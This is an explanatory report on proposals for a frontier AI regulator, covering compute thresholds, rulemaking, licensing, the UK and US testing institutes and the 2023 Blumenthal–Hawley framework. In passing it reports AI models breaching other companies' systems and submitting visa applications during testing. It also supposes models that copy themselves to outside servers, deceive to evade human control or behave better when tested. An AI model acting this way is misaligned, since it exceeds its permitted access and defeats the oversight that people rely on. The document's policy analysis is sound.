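# Proposals for a dedicated frontier AI regulator with broad rulemaking authority

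## What would a frontier AI regulator be?

A frontier AI regulator would be a public body with legal power to make, apply or enforce binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, legislators and researchers in the United States and Britain have proposed several designs. Neither country had created such a regulator at the national level by December 2026. Each has a government institute that tests new models, but developers can refuse the testing. The proposed designs differ mainly in which powers the regulator would have and how much detail the legislature would leave it to decide.

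### Which models, and whose

"Frontier AI" ordinarily means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave a definition closer to what a law would need. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

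The word "foundation" excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules. Those may be dangerous too, but the paper proposes leaving them to more targeted laws. The word "could" deliberately includes models not yet shown to be dangerous, because many of the steps the paper proposes for developers, such as a risk assessment before release, have to happen before anyone knows what the model can do.

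Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for singling out these few developers. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, because a developer trains a model on a simple objective (predicting the next piece of text) and finds out afterwards what it has learned. Once a model is in wide use, its developer has trouble preventing harm from it. And models can spread quickly, which lets people get around whatever safeguards the developer built. The narrow focus is also practical, because training at the frontier costs so much that a regulator would deal with a handful of large companies and could leave everyone else alone. In 2023 they thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools breached other companies' systems (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety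 tests, White House official says*).

The everyday meaning and the white paper's meaning cover much the same models on any given day, but they diverge over time. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So within a year a model can stop being one of the most capable but remain just as dangerous, and by then anyone can download a near equivalent. A law that covered only the current leading models would no longer apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that once regulators know which systems are dangerous, regulators can also identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities short of the state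 of the art.

They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. A company has to be able to tell whether the law applies to it, and the usual first answer is a compute threshold: an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act has a line at 10^25 operations and California's 2025 frontier AI law one at 10^26. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of the model's parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would then take

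6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

just over the Californian line. The developer can do this sum before training starts, which is the threshold's great merit, since duties can then begin before the model exists. The weakness is that compute is only a stand-in for capability. Better data and better algorithms can produce a state-of-the-art model with less of it, so any fixed number goes stale and somebody has to be able to change it.

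### A statute and the rules under it

A statute is an act of the legislature, and only the legislature can amend it. In delegated rulemaking, the legislature gives an agency or minister the power to write rules within limits set by statute. A rule within those limits binds a company as firmly as the statute does, but a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond them.

If Congress writes the compute threshold of 10^26 into an act, changing it takes another act. If Congress instead directs an agency to set the threshold and keep it up to date, the agency can change it by rule. That grant of authority is narrow because it covers only one number. A broad grant might direct the agency to set whatever safety standards it finds necessary to protect the public from frontier models, so the agency would decide what developers must do. Proposals for "broad rulemaking authority" mean something close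 to the broad grant, and most of the argument over them is about how broad it should be.

US agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment. The agency must consider the comments and publish the final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The process can take years. An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but must defend that choice if someone sues. Courts can also set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or exceeds the agency's authority. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a vague grant of power over AI would be a risky basis for rules. Agencies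 also issue guidance, which is quicker to produce but not binding.

Britain's equivalent is secondary legislation, most of it in the form of statutory instruments. An act of Parliament, the "parent act", empowers a minister to make regulations on a given subject and sets how much control Parliament keeps over them. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses normally have to approve the instrument before it can take effect. Under the more common negative procedure, the minister makes the instrument and it stays law unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. Annulments are very rare. Parliament normally can't amend the text under either procedure. Parliament usually gives these powers to ministers, but it can also give rulemaking power to an expert body. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and investment firms, writes its own rulebook under powers in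 an act of 2000.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

Rulemaking is one of several powers a regulator may have. The list below orders them roughly from mildest to most intrusive and gives an invented example of each.

1. Demand information. Every frontier developer must report within three days any incident in which its model breaks into an outside computer system, and pays a fine if it conceals one.
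2. Compel access for testing. A developer must let the regulator's own staff work with a new model for 30 days before release, whether or not it wants them there.
3. Set binding standards. A rule obliges all frontier developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with specified security measures.
4. Order corrections. Testers find that one company's safeguards fail to block requests for help with nerve agents, and the regulator issues a corrective order, a binding instruction to fix that failing within two weeks.
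5. License. Training a model above the compute threshold is unlawful without prior permission, so a company has to submit its safety plan and wait for an answer before it begins.
6. Stop training or release. A model starts copying itself to outside servers and the regulator orders the developer to shut it down that day. Where such an order is temporary and answers an imminent and severe danger, it is an emergency order.

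The order of the last two is debatable. Under licensing, which was central to the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023, no developer may proceed until it has shown that it should be allowed to. A power to stop leaves companies free until the regulator makes the case for intervening. By that measure, licensing is the heavier burden on the industry. But a refused license leaves a company where it was, while a stop order can halt a training run after the company has spent heavily on it, or withdraw a product that customers rely on.

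A regulator can also be designed with one power but without another it needs. A body that can compel access but cannot order corrections may discover a serious danger and only be able to write to the company about it. One that sets standards also needs the power to demand information, because otherwise it has no good way to find out who is breaking them. Anderljung and colleagues asked for standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and some means of securing compliance, which they thought self-regulation was unlikely to achieve on its own. They left open whether compliance should be secured by an authority that punishes breaches or by requiring a license for release, and potentially for development as well.

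All six are legal powers, but governments can do a good deal without any of them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such control may be as restrictive as licensing while it lasts. But licensing rests on a statute that specifies who must apply and what they must show, and applicants who are refused can usually appeal.

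A demand for information can be just as hard to classify. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies they had to report and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. The task force called reporting a national security obligation and said it was not voluntary. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Without these, the demand falls short of the first power on the list.

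### Why a testing institute is not a regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is probably the strongest body of its kind. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their public release, but it holds none of the six powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and help companies and governments share information voluntarily. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

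*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But developers give AISI access voluntarily, and in September 2026 that access was interrupted. The White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. That month Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration then dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI had no power to compel access in the meantime. That would take legislation, which British ministers have planned but never carried through.

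On October 12, with testing under way again, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan was giving advice, but a regulator with the last power on the list could have made it an order.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence later in 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers, under which the center tests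 models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The tests of hacking ability that the administration finalized that August are also voluntary, Rozen reported.

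A body that tests products can also regulate them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, draws a comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. It can also order recalls, which are a type of corrective order. Its engineers and CAISI's do comparable work, but a statute obliges car manufacturers to act on what the highway agency finds.

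Whether a statute would turn AISI and CAISI into regulators depends on what it contains. A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets out its functions, but the act need not give it power to compel anyone. Congress created NIST, for example, in 1901 under another name and has amended its founding statute many times since, yet companies follow most of its standards only if they choose to.

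CAISI's recent history suggests how a statutory footing could help. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, ABC News reported. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it. The next director resigned after a few months, and the center has since stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An act could make most of this harder to do by giving the director a fixed term and imposing a duty to publish. To shorten AISI's 17 days without access, an act would also have had to require developers to hand over their models and penalize those that refused. Even then, a British act would have real force only against companies with sales or staff in Britain that they did not want to lose.

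## Why give wide powers to a new body?

The first argument for a powerful regulator is that developers know more about their models than the government does. A developer can work with a new model for months before any outsider sees it, and it mostly chooses what to report. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) oppose an all-purpose AI agency, but their paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* accepts that companies may learn of new risks while the government lacks the ability to identify, verify or act on them. Few people who could close this gap were joining the government. In 2022, under 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service.

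A model's abilities also keep changing after its release. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), connect it to outside tools or find better ways of prompting it. Users got much better answers from existing language models just by telling them to reason step by step. So if Congress wrote safety tests into a statute to suit a model on the day of its release, the tests might miss what the model could do six months later, and Congress would have to pass another statute to correct them.

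Some mistakes with AI models can't be undone. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, and nobody can recall those copies. If a leaked model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a fine after the leak would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models that could cause harm too serious for after-the-fact remedies.

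Developers have promised to manage these risks themselves, and they test their models and publish safety policies. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, gave several reasons not to rely on this. Competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. The researchers also thought that democratic governments should have a say in how such a consequential technology develops. Governments can do little to enforce voluntary promises, and US policy in 2026 was deliberately voluntary. In June an executive order set up a framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order bars any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

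Together these points favor a division of labor. The legislature would set the goals, such as models that don't help people build weapons. An expert body would write the detailed requirements, enforce them and update them as the technology changes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, made a current version of the case in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate on September 16, 2026. They pointed to that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. They described no incident in detail, so the letter is better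 evidence that a broad coalition now wants these measures than that the measures are needed.

None of this shows that the body should be new. The coalition named no agency, and Anderljung and colleagues expressly took no view on whether to use a new agency or an existing one. The case for a new body also requires showing that no existing agency has both the expertise and the legal authority. The case for wide powers has a tension too, because an agency that knows less than the companies may write bad rules. Supporters answer that the agency can make companies share what they know and need not begin with detailed rules.

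### Standards, reporting and licenses

Anderljung and colleagues wanted AI researchers, safety experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop the standards together. Developers would try out safety practices, the best would become voluntary standards, and some of those would eventually become law. As initial standards, they proposed that developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, and that outside experts check the work. After release, developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months.

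Under the proposal, the assessment would determine whether and how a company could release the model. For example, if an assistant could help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine, its developer could release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should keep it from the public and consider deleting it.

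To check whether companies were following its rules, a regulator would need registration and reporting requirements, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. It would also have to protect the information it collected, since details of frontier models would attract spies and thieves.

A supervisory authority could impose escalating penalties on companies that broke the standards, from publishing their names to fining them and, in egregious cases, shutting them out of the market. Licensing requirements would apply before any breach. A license to release a model widely would resemble the approval of a new drug. A license to develop one would be more unusual, but a release license would come too late if thieves took the model beforehand, and it wouldn't cover a powerful model that a company may use internally without ever releasing. There are precedents for such early controls. Experimental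 aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues set a high standard for licensing: evidence of a risk of large-scale harm, and signs that other approaches were inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models of that time could be excessive. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed breaches of other companies' systems. These bring the evidence closer to that standard, but they did not amount to large-scale harm.

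Proponents also acknowledged risks. Compliance costs slow innovation and could even hamper safety research. Rules written too early might lock in immature practices. A regulator might keep widening its definition of a dangerous capability, which the legislature could limit by listing the factors the regulator must consider. Companies might move abroad, though a country can reduce the incentive by applying its rules to any model that people there can use. Licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, industry might capture the regulator, and politicians might abuse its powers.

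The scheme also assumes that training a frontier model stays expensive. If millions of people could afford to do it, a regulator would have to concentrate on how people use models and on defenses against misuse.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues explained how a regulator could start work before it knows exactly what to require. A rule prescribes or forbids a particular behavior, such as driving above 70 miles per hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to work out how to meet it. American biosafety guidelines include rules on where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. British financial law includes the principle that firms should treat customers fairly.

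Take the protection of model weights. Congress could require developers to "store model weights securely", or it could list controls. Suppose the list says that a company must encrypt the weights, have two employees approve every copy and let no more than one gigabyte an hour leave the servers that hold them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A thief who had broken in and was copying it out at the maximum rate would need

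2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per hour = 2,000 hours, or about 83 days,

which gives the company a good chance of noticing. Now suppose that engineers learn to store the same model at half a byte per parameter with little loss of quality. The thief needs only 500 hours, or about 21 days. The company still complies with every control on the list, but it has lost three-quarters of the protection that the limit gave.

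Under the principle, the company would have to tighten the limit on its own. But an inspector can check the limit in an afternoon, whereas the company and the regulator could argue for months about whether 21 days is secure enough. A new company's lawyers would also find it hard to draw up a budget from the principle. Schuett and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally. Rules give more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking or gaming, as in Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but regulators need more skill and money to enforce them.

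The choice can differ between requirements. It depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and whether companies' incentives match the public's. Theft of files is an old problem and security engineers agree on many basic controls, so a regulator could probably write some rules about it early. There is no comparable agreement on how to show that a model isn't deceiving its testers.

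For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely monitored how developers applied them and governments urgently hired experts. As safety practices matured, more requirements would become rules. These requirements can be set out at different levels of detail. An act might require secure storage, a regulation might name the kind of attacker that the defenses must withstand, and a technical standard might contain the limit of one gigabyte an hour. Changing the limit would take only a new version of the standard. This is a strong argument for broad rulemaking power, because an agency with narrow power would have to return to the legislature each time it wanted to turn another principle into a rule.

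The recommendation rests on several assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, since judging practices takes expertise too. If the agency can't tell a good security plan from a bad one, a company bound only by a principle is in effect regulating itself. The plan therefore depends on close oversight and rapid hiring.

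Not all industries move from principles to rules. The US nuclear regulator began with specific requirements but moved toward principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and people still found them too burdensome. But the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas in AI the companies know more than regulators.

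### Would the tools work?

Guha and colleagues examined four common tools for regulating AI and found practical problems with each.

| Tool | What it requires | Technical problem | Institutional problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish information about their systems | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to decide what matters and verify it |
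| Registration | Companies give the government information about certain systems | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Large numbers of systems, evasion and overlap between agencies |
| Licensing | Companies meet set criteria before developing or releasing a system | Standards are hard to set before anyone knows how people will use the system | Staff must approve, monitor and revoke licenses |
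| Auditing | Auditors check a system against rules or standards | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit |

These problems arise with licensing, for example. A crash test works because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but a foundation model has no single use to imitate in a test. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new license. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already faces a version of this problem, having approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024 under a process suited to equipment that changes less often. Setting up a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for AI licensing would take months if not years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research.

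These objections are weaker against a frontier regulator than against a regulator of all AI. A body that supervises a handful of developers would have few systems to register. It could also test for specific dangers, such as whether a model helps people make nerve agents, without having to predict every use of the model. The shortage of experts is serious, but it affects disclosure and auditing as well as licensing. It also looks easier to overcome than it did, because Britain's AI Security Institute has hired many technical staff.

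Guha and colleagues also found that the categories overlap. If a company must submit an audit for government review before it can release a model, the audit requirement works like a license. A legislature could therefore reject licensing by name and still enact something close to it. They preferred to begin with mandatory and voluntary reports of harmful incidents, which need relatively little government expertise, and with private audits under public oversight. They modeled the audit system on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

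### Existing regulators

Guha and colleagues' main argument against a new "superregulator" is that at least eight US agencies already have some authority over AI. For example, the FDA covers medical devices, the Department of Transportation covers self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission covers hiring tools. These agencies know their fields. A new one would have to coordinate with them or absorb their powers, and might hire away their few AI experts. Guha and colleagues also found the record of similar reorganizations uninspiring, and quoted the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared presidents' enthusiasm for reorganizations to people's enthusiasm for fad diets.

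This is a good argument against moving all AI regulation into one agency, but a frontier regulator could leave hiring tools and medical devices to the agencies that already regulate them. Some overlap would remain. If the frontier regulator ordered a developer to change a model's safeguards, a medical device built on that model might behave differently, and the FDA might have to review the device again.

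Existing agencies also leave a gap, because their powers mostly concern particular products and uses, while a general-purpose model can do damage outside any regulated sector. Anderljung and colleagues noted that criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than hospitals or banks. A model can also break into another company's systems during testing, before it is part of any product. If Congress gave an existing agency the power to deal with such cases, it would be creating most of a frontier regulator inside that agency.

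Sometimes it is better to intervene outside AI. Guha and colleagues argued that investigating the laboratories that synthesize DNA may do more to prevent biological weapons than restricting language models. They also showed that Wikipedia contained pointers much like those that students had obtained from chatbots in a 2023 study. That comparison is too old to be good evidence about current models, but the point about laboratories still holds, and Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders. The argument doesn't apply well to hacking, though, because an attacker needs no comparable physical supplier.

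### Liability

Liability law does not require an expert agency to decide in advance what is safe. If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, each would have a reason to look for precautions, and each would know its own model better than any official. This may work well for moderate harms that a court can trace to a company.

It works less well for the disasters that motivate frontier regulation. Schuett and colleagues noted that the cost might exceed what a developer could pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

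0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year,

but the most the company can expect to pay is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

Suppose a risk costs an AI developer $100 million a year and everyone else ten times as much. If the developer cared only about money, it would spend no more than $100 million a year to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but insurers' funds, like the developer's, are limited.

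Courts would also have to decide who is liable. Guha and colleagues give the example of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which makes employers audit the tools they use even if another company built them. Some critics think the builder should be liable. Guha and colleagues also warn that people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination struggle to prove it, partly because companies can claim the algorithm's workings are trade secrets. Audits and incident reports would give these people better evidence, so regulation could make liability more effective.

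### Disclosure alone

A lighter approach would require companies to disclose their risks and let others decide how to respond. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, from Asimov's Addendum, takes American securities law as its model. After the 1929 crash, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required listed companies to report material risks annually, quarterly and after important events. Auditors, banks and investors rely on those reports.

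Disclosure would do the most to close the gap in knowledge, and it would make most other regulation easier. But the public can't opt out of a pandemic or an attack on the power grid after reading about the risk, as investors can by selling their shares. Some findings, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, would also be dangerous to publish, so companies would have to report them confidentially to someone who could act on them.

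The example of the SEC weakens the case against an AI regulator. The SEC writes detailed rules about what companies must disclose, and it can bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies. An AI disclosure law on the same model would need an agency with considerable rulemaking power.

### A detailed statute

Congress could instead write all the requirements itself. Elected legislators would then decide how to trade safety against openness or privacy. Guha and colleagues warn that if Congress enacts only general principles, companies and officials will make those choices. A detailed statute would also give developers more certainty and avoid lawsuits over whether an agency had exceeded its powers.

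If Congress wrote the detailed rules itself, it would have to agree on them, and then agree again whenever they went out of date. Guha and colleagues noted that it had spent a decade on comprehensive privacy and platform legislation without passing any. Congress could build some flexibility into a statute. For example, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a compute threshold could fall automatically, by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests. But a formula can only adjust a number already in the statute. If models developed a dangerous ability that no one had foreseen, Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could require developers to test for it.

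Congress could reasonably make the biggest decisions itself, such as which harms matter, which companies the law covers and whether anyone needs a license. It could also cap penalties and list the factors the regulator must weigh. The regulator would choose the tests, security controls and reporting deadlines, which are most likely to need changing.

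## What did the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework propose?

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework of about 500 words for an American AI law. Its main proposal was an independent body that would license companies developing advanced AI. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of that year, but no licensing bill had appeared by then. In 2025 the two senators introduced a related bill that replaced the license with compulsory testing.

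### The hearing of May 2023

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On May 16, 2023, they heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three specific reforms. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers.

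Altman's endorsement was narrower than it sounded. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and registration can mean only that a company tells the government what it is doing. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023, so OpenAI's own products wouldn't yet have needed a license. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be, Altman said that an amount of compute would be the easiest test but a list of capabilities would be more accurate. He suggested the ability to help create new biological agents or to manipulate people's beliefs.

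The other witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a cabinet-level organization, a safety review before wide release like the one for new drugs, and the power to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Montgomery said, "I don't think so," though she later accepted that Congress might look into a tailored one. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but unless it gave them money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around 'em".

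Altman's support didn't last. When he testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his 2023 testimony.

### The five parts

The senators announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington. The Office of Senator Blumenthal published the text, which has five parts.

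1. Licensing. An independent oversight body would license developers.
2. Liability. The oversight body and injured people could take AI companies to court for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. It would also directly prohibit some harms, such as sexual deepfakes of real people.
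3. National security. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.
4. Transparency. Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety. Users would learn when they were dealing with an AI system, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and harmful incidents.
5. Consumers and children. People would get notice when a company used AI to make decisions about them, and a right to have a human review the decision. Generative AI for children would face strict limits.

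Much of this could become law without a new regulator. Courts can apply liability rules, for instance, and the Commerce Department already runs export controls.

### Who would need a license, and on what terms

The framework's five-sentence licensing section would require companies to register with the oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators gave GPT-4 as their example of a general-purpose model. It was OpenAI's leading model at the time, so they wanted licensing to start with products that Altman had thought did not need it yet.

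The framework covers high-risk uses, which makes its scope much wider than a frontier regulator's. A small firm that sells face-matching software to the police would have to register, even though its model is cheap to train and can't help anyone design a pathogen. The oversight body would need experts on wrongful arrests as well as nerve agents, and would have far more companies to supervise.

To get a license, a developer would register information about its models and maintain four programs: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data it collects and trains on) and harmful incident reporting. The oversight body could audit license applicants. It would also report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on jobs.

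The senators, both former state attorneys general, suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general "concurrent" authority, which would let them enforce the same federal law alongside the oversight body. A state could then sue a developer when the federal body lacked the staff or the will to do so, but a company might face several attorneys general with different ideas of what counts as adequate testing.

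The framework would apply strong conflict-of-interest rules to the body's staff. The senators wanted to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the industry it regulates, and the "revolving door" through which people move between an agency and the companies it oversees. This would be hard because the body would badly need qualified people, many of whom would have worked for the companies it licensed. The difficulty was apparent at the May hearing, when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

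### What the senators left open

*Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of a hearing on September 12, 2023, shows that the framework was deliberately brief. Blumenthal said the senators had circulated it to get comments and had "no pride of authorship". But the missing details would determine how powerful the regulator was.

The word "sophisticated" doesn't give companies a measurable standard for deciding whether a model needs a license. A compute threshold would, but whether it covered GPT-4, the senators' own example, would depend on the number chosen. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so a threshold of 10^25 would have covered it, while a threshold of 10^26, five times the estimate, would not have.

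It is also unclear what a license would permit. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, took it to be a license to develop a model. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the September hearing that a company couldn't make a model "available" until it had a license, which sounds like a license to release one. Smith's reading would leave out models that a company only uses internally. The senators did not specify whether each model would need its own license or whether one license would cover everything a company built.

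The framework also left the oversight body's legal form undecided. Blumenthal told the hearing that there were many names for such an entity and mentioned Connecticut's Office of Artificial Intelligence. The legal form matters because a commission whose members serve fixed terms is much harder for a president to control than an office whose head the president can dismiss. The framework called the body "independent", which could describe either, depending on who uses the word.

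The framework does not explicitly give the body power to make rules, though Blumenthal evidently expected it to have some, since he spoke of an entity that "adopts new rules". If researchers discovered that models could recognize tests and behave better during them, a body with rulemaking power could require every licensed developer to check for this. Without that power, it could only argue that the words "pre-deployment testing" implied the check, and a developer could dispute that in court.

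The senators named no budget or source of funds, despite Blumenthal's warning in May. Congress could fund the body each year, but it could also cut that funding when companies complained. License fees would be steadier, but the body would then depend on money from companies whose applications it might need to refuse.

The framework's most serious omission is the grounds for refusing a license. All four license conditions require a company to maintain certain programs, regardless of what those programs reveal. A developer with an excellent testing program would meet the testing condition even if the tests showed that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If the body refused the license, the developer could reasonably object that Congress never made safety a requirement. Altman's version was stricter, because a model would have had to pass specific tests. The framework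 also provided no appeal and set no deadline for a decision, so the body could have blocked a model by never answering. It didn't mention revoking a license or stopping a model in an emergency.

### How people reacted

Microsoft was the framework's most prominent corporate supporter. In May 2023, its president, Brad Smith, had already called for a federal agency that could license AI products, according to Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023). His written testimony for the September hearing, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported licensing by an independent body, though many important details remained unresolved. He told the senators that a license was indispensable for frontier models and some high-risk uses, but that one agency couldn't handle everything. He said the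 Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess AI itself.

Microsoft's Smith also wanted the framework to require licenses for data centers that run AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, and to make developers of highly capable models use licensed cloud services. He praised the senators for recognizing the need for "safety brakes", by which he meant engineering controls that let an operator shut off an AI system running something like the grid. The safety brakes in the framework are notice of automated decisions and a right to human review, which would not stop a malfunctioning grid controller. People could therefore easily endorse the framework while imagining different laws.

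Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January, so its support and Altman's were not independent endorsements. Microsoft also sells cloud services, and critics of licensing suspect that large companies favor it because licenses would be harder for smaller rivals to get.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the same hearing that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary "half measures" that companies tend to turn into box-checking. This is a strong criticism of the license conditions, since a company can maintain the four required programs only on paper. Hartzog wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems and to ban some uses, such as emotion recognition. Kennedy doubted that senators knew enough yet to write a good bill and expected them to take "baby steps".

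Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought that Congress would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harms that licensing was supposed to address. As a starting point, it offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms that AI systems have caused. The catalog would help define familiar harms such as wrongful arrests, but it would help less with disasters that haven't happened yet, which are the main reason for licensing frontier models.

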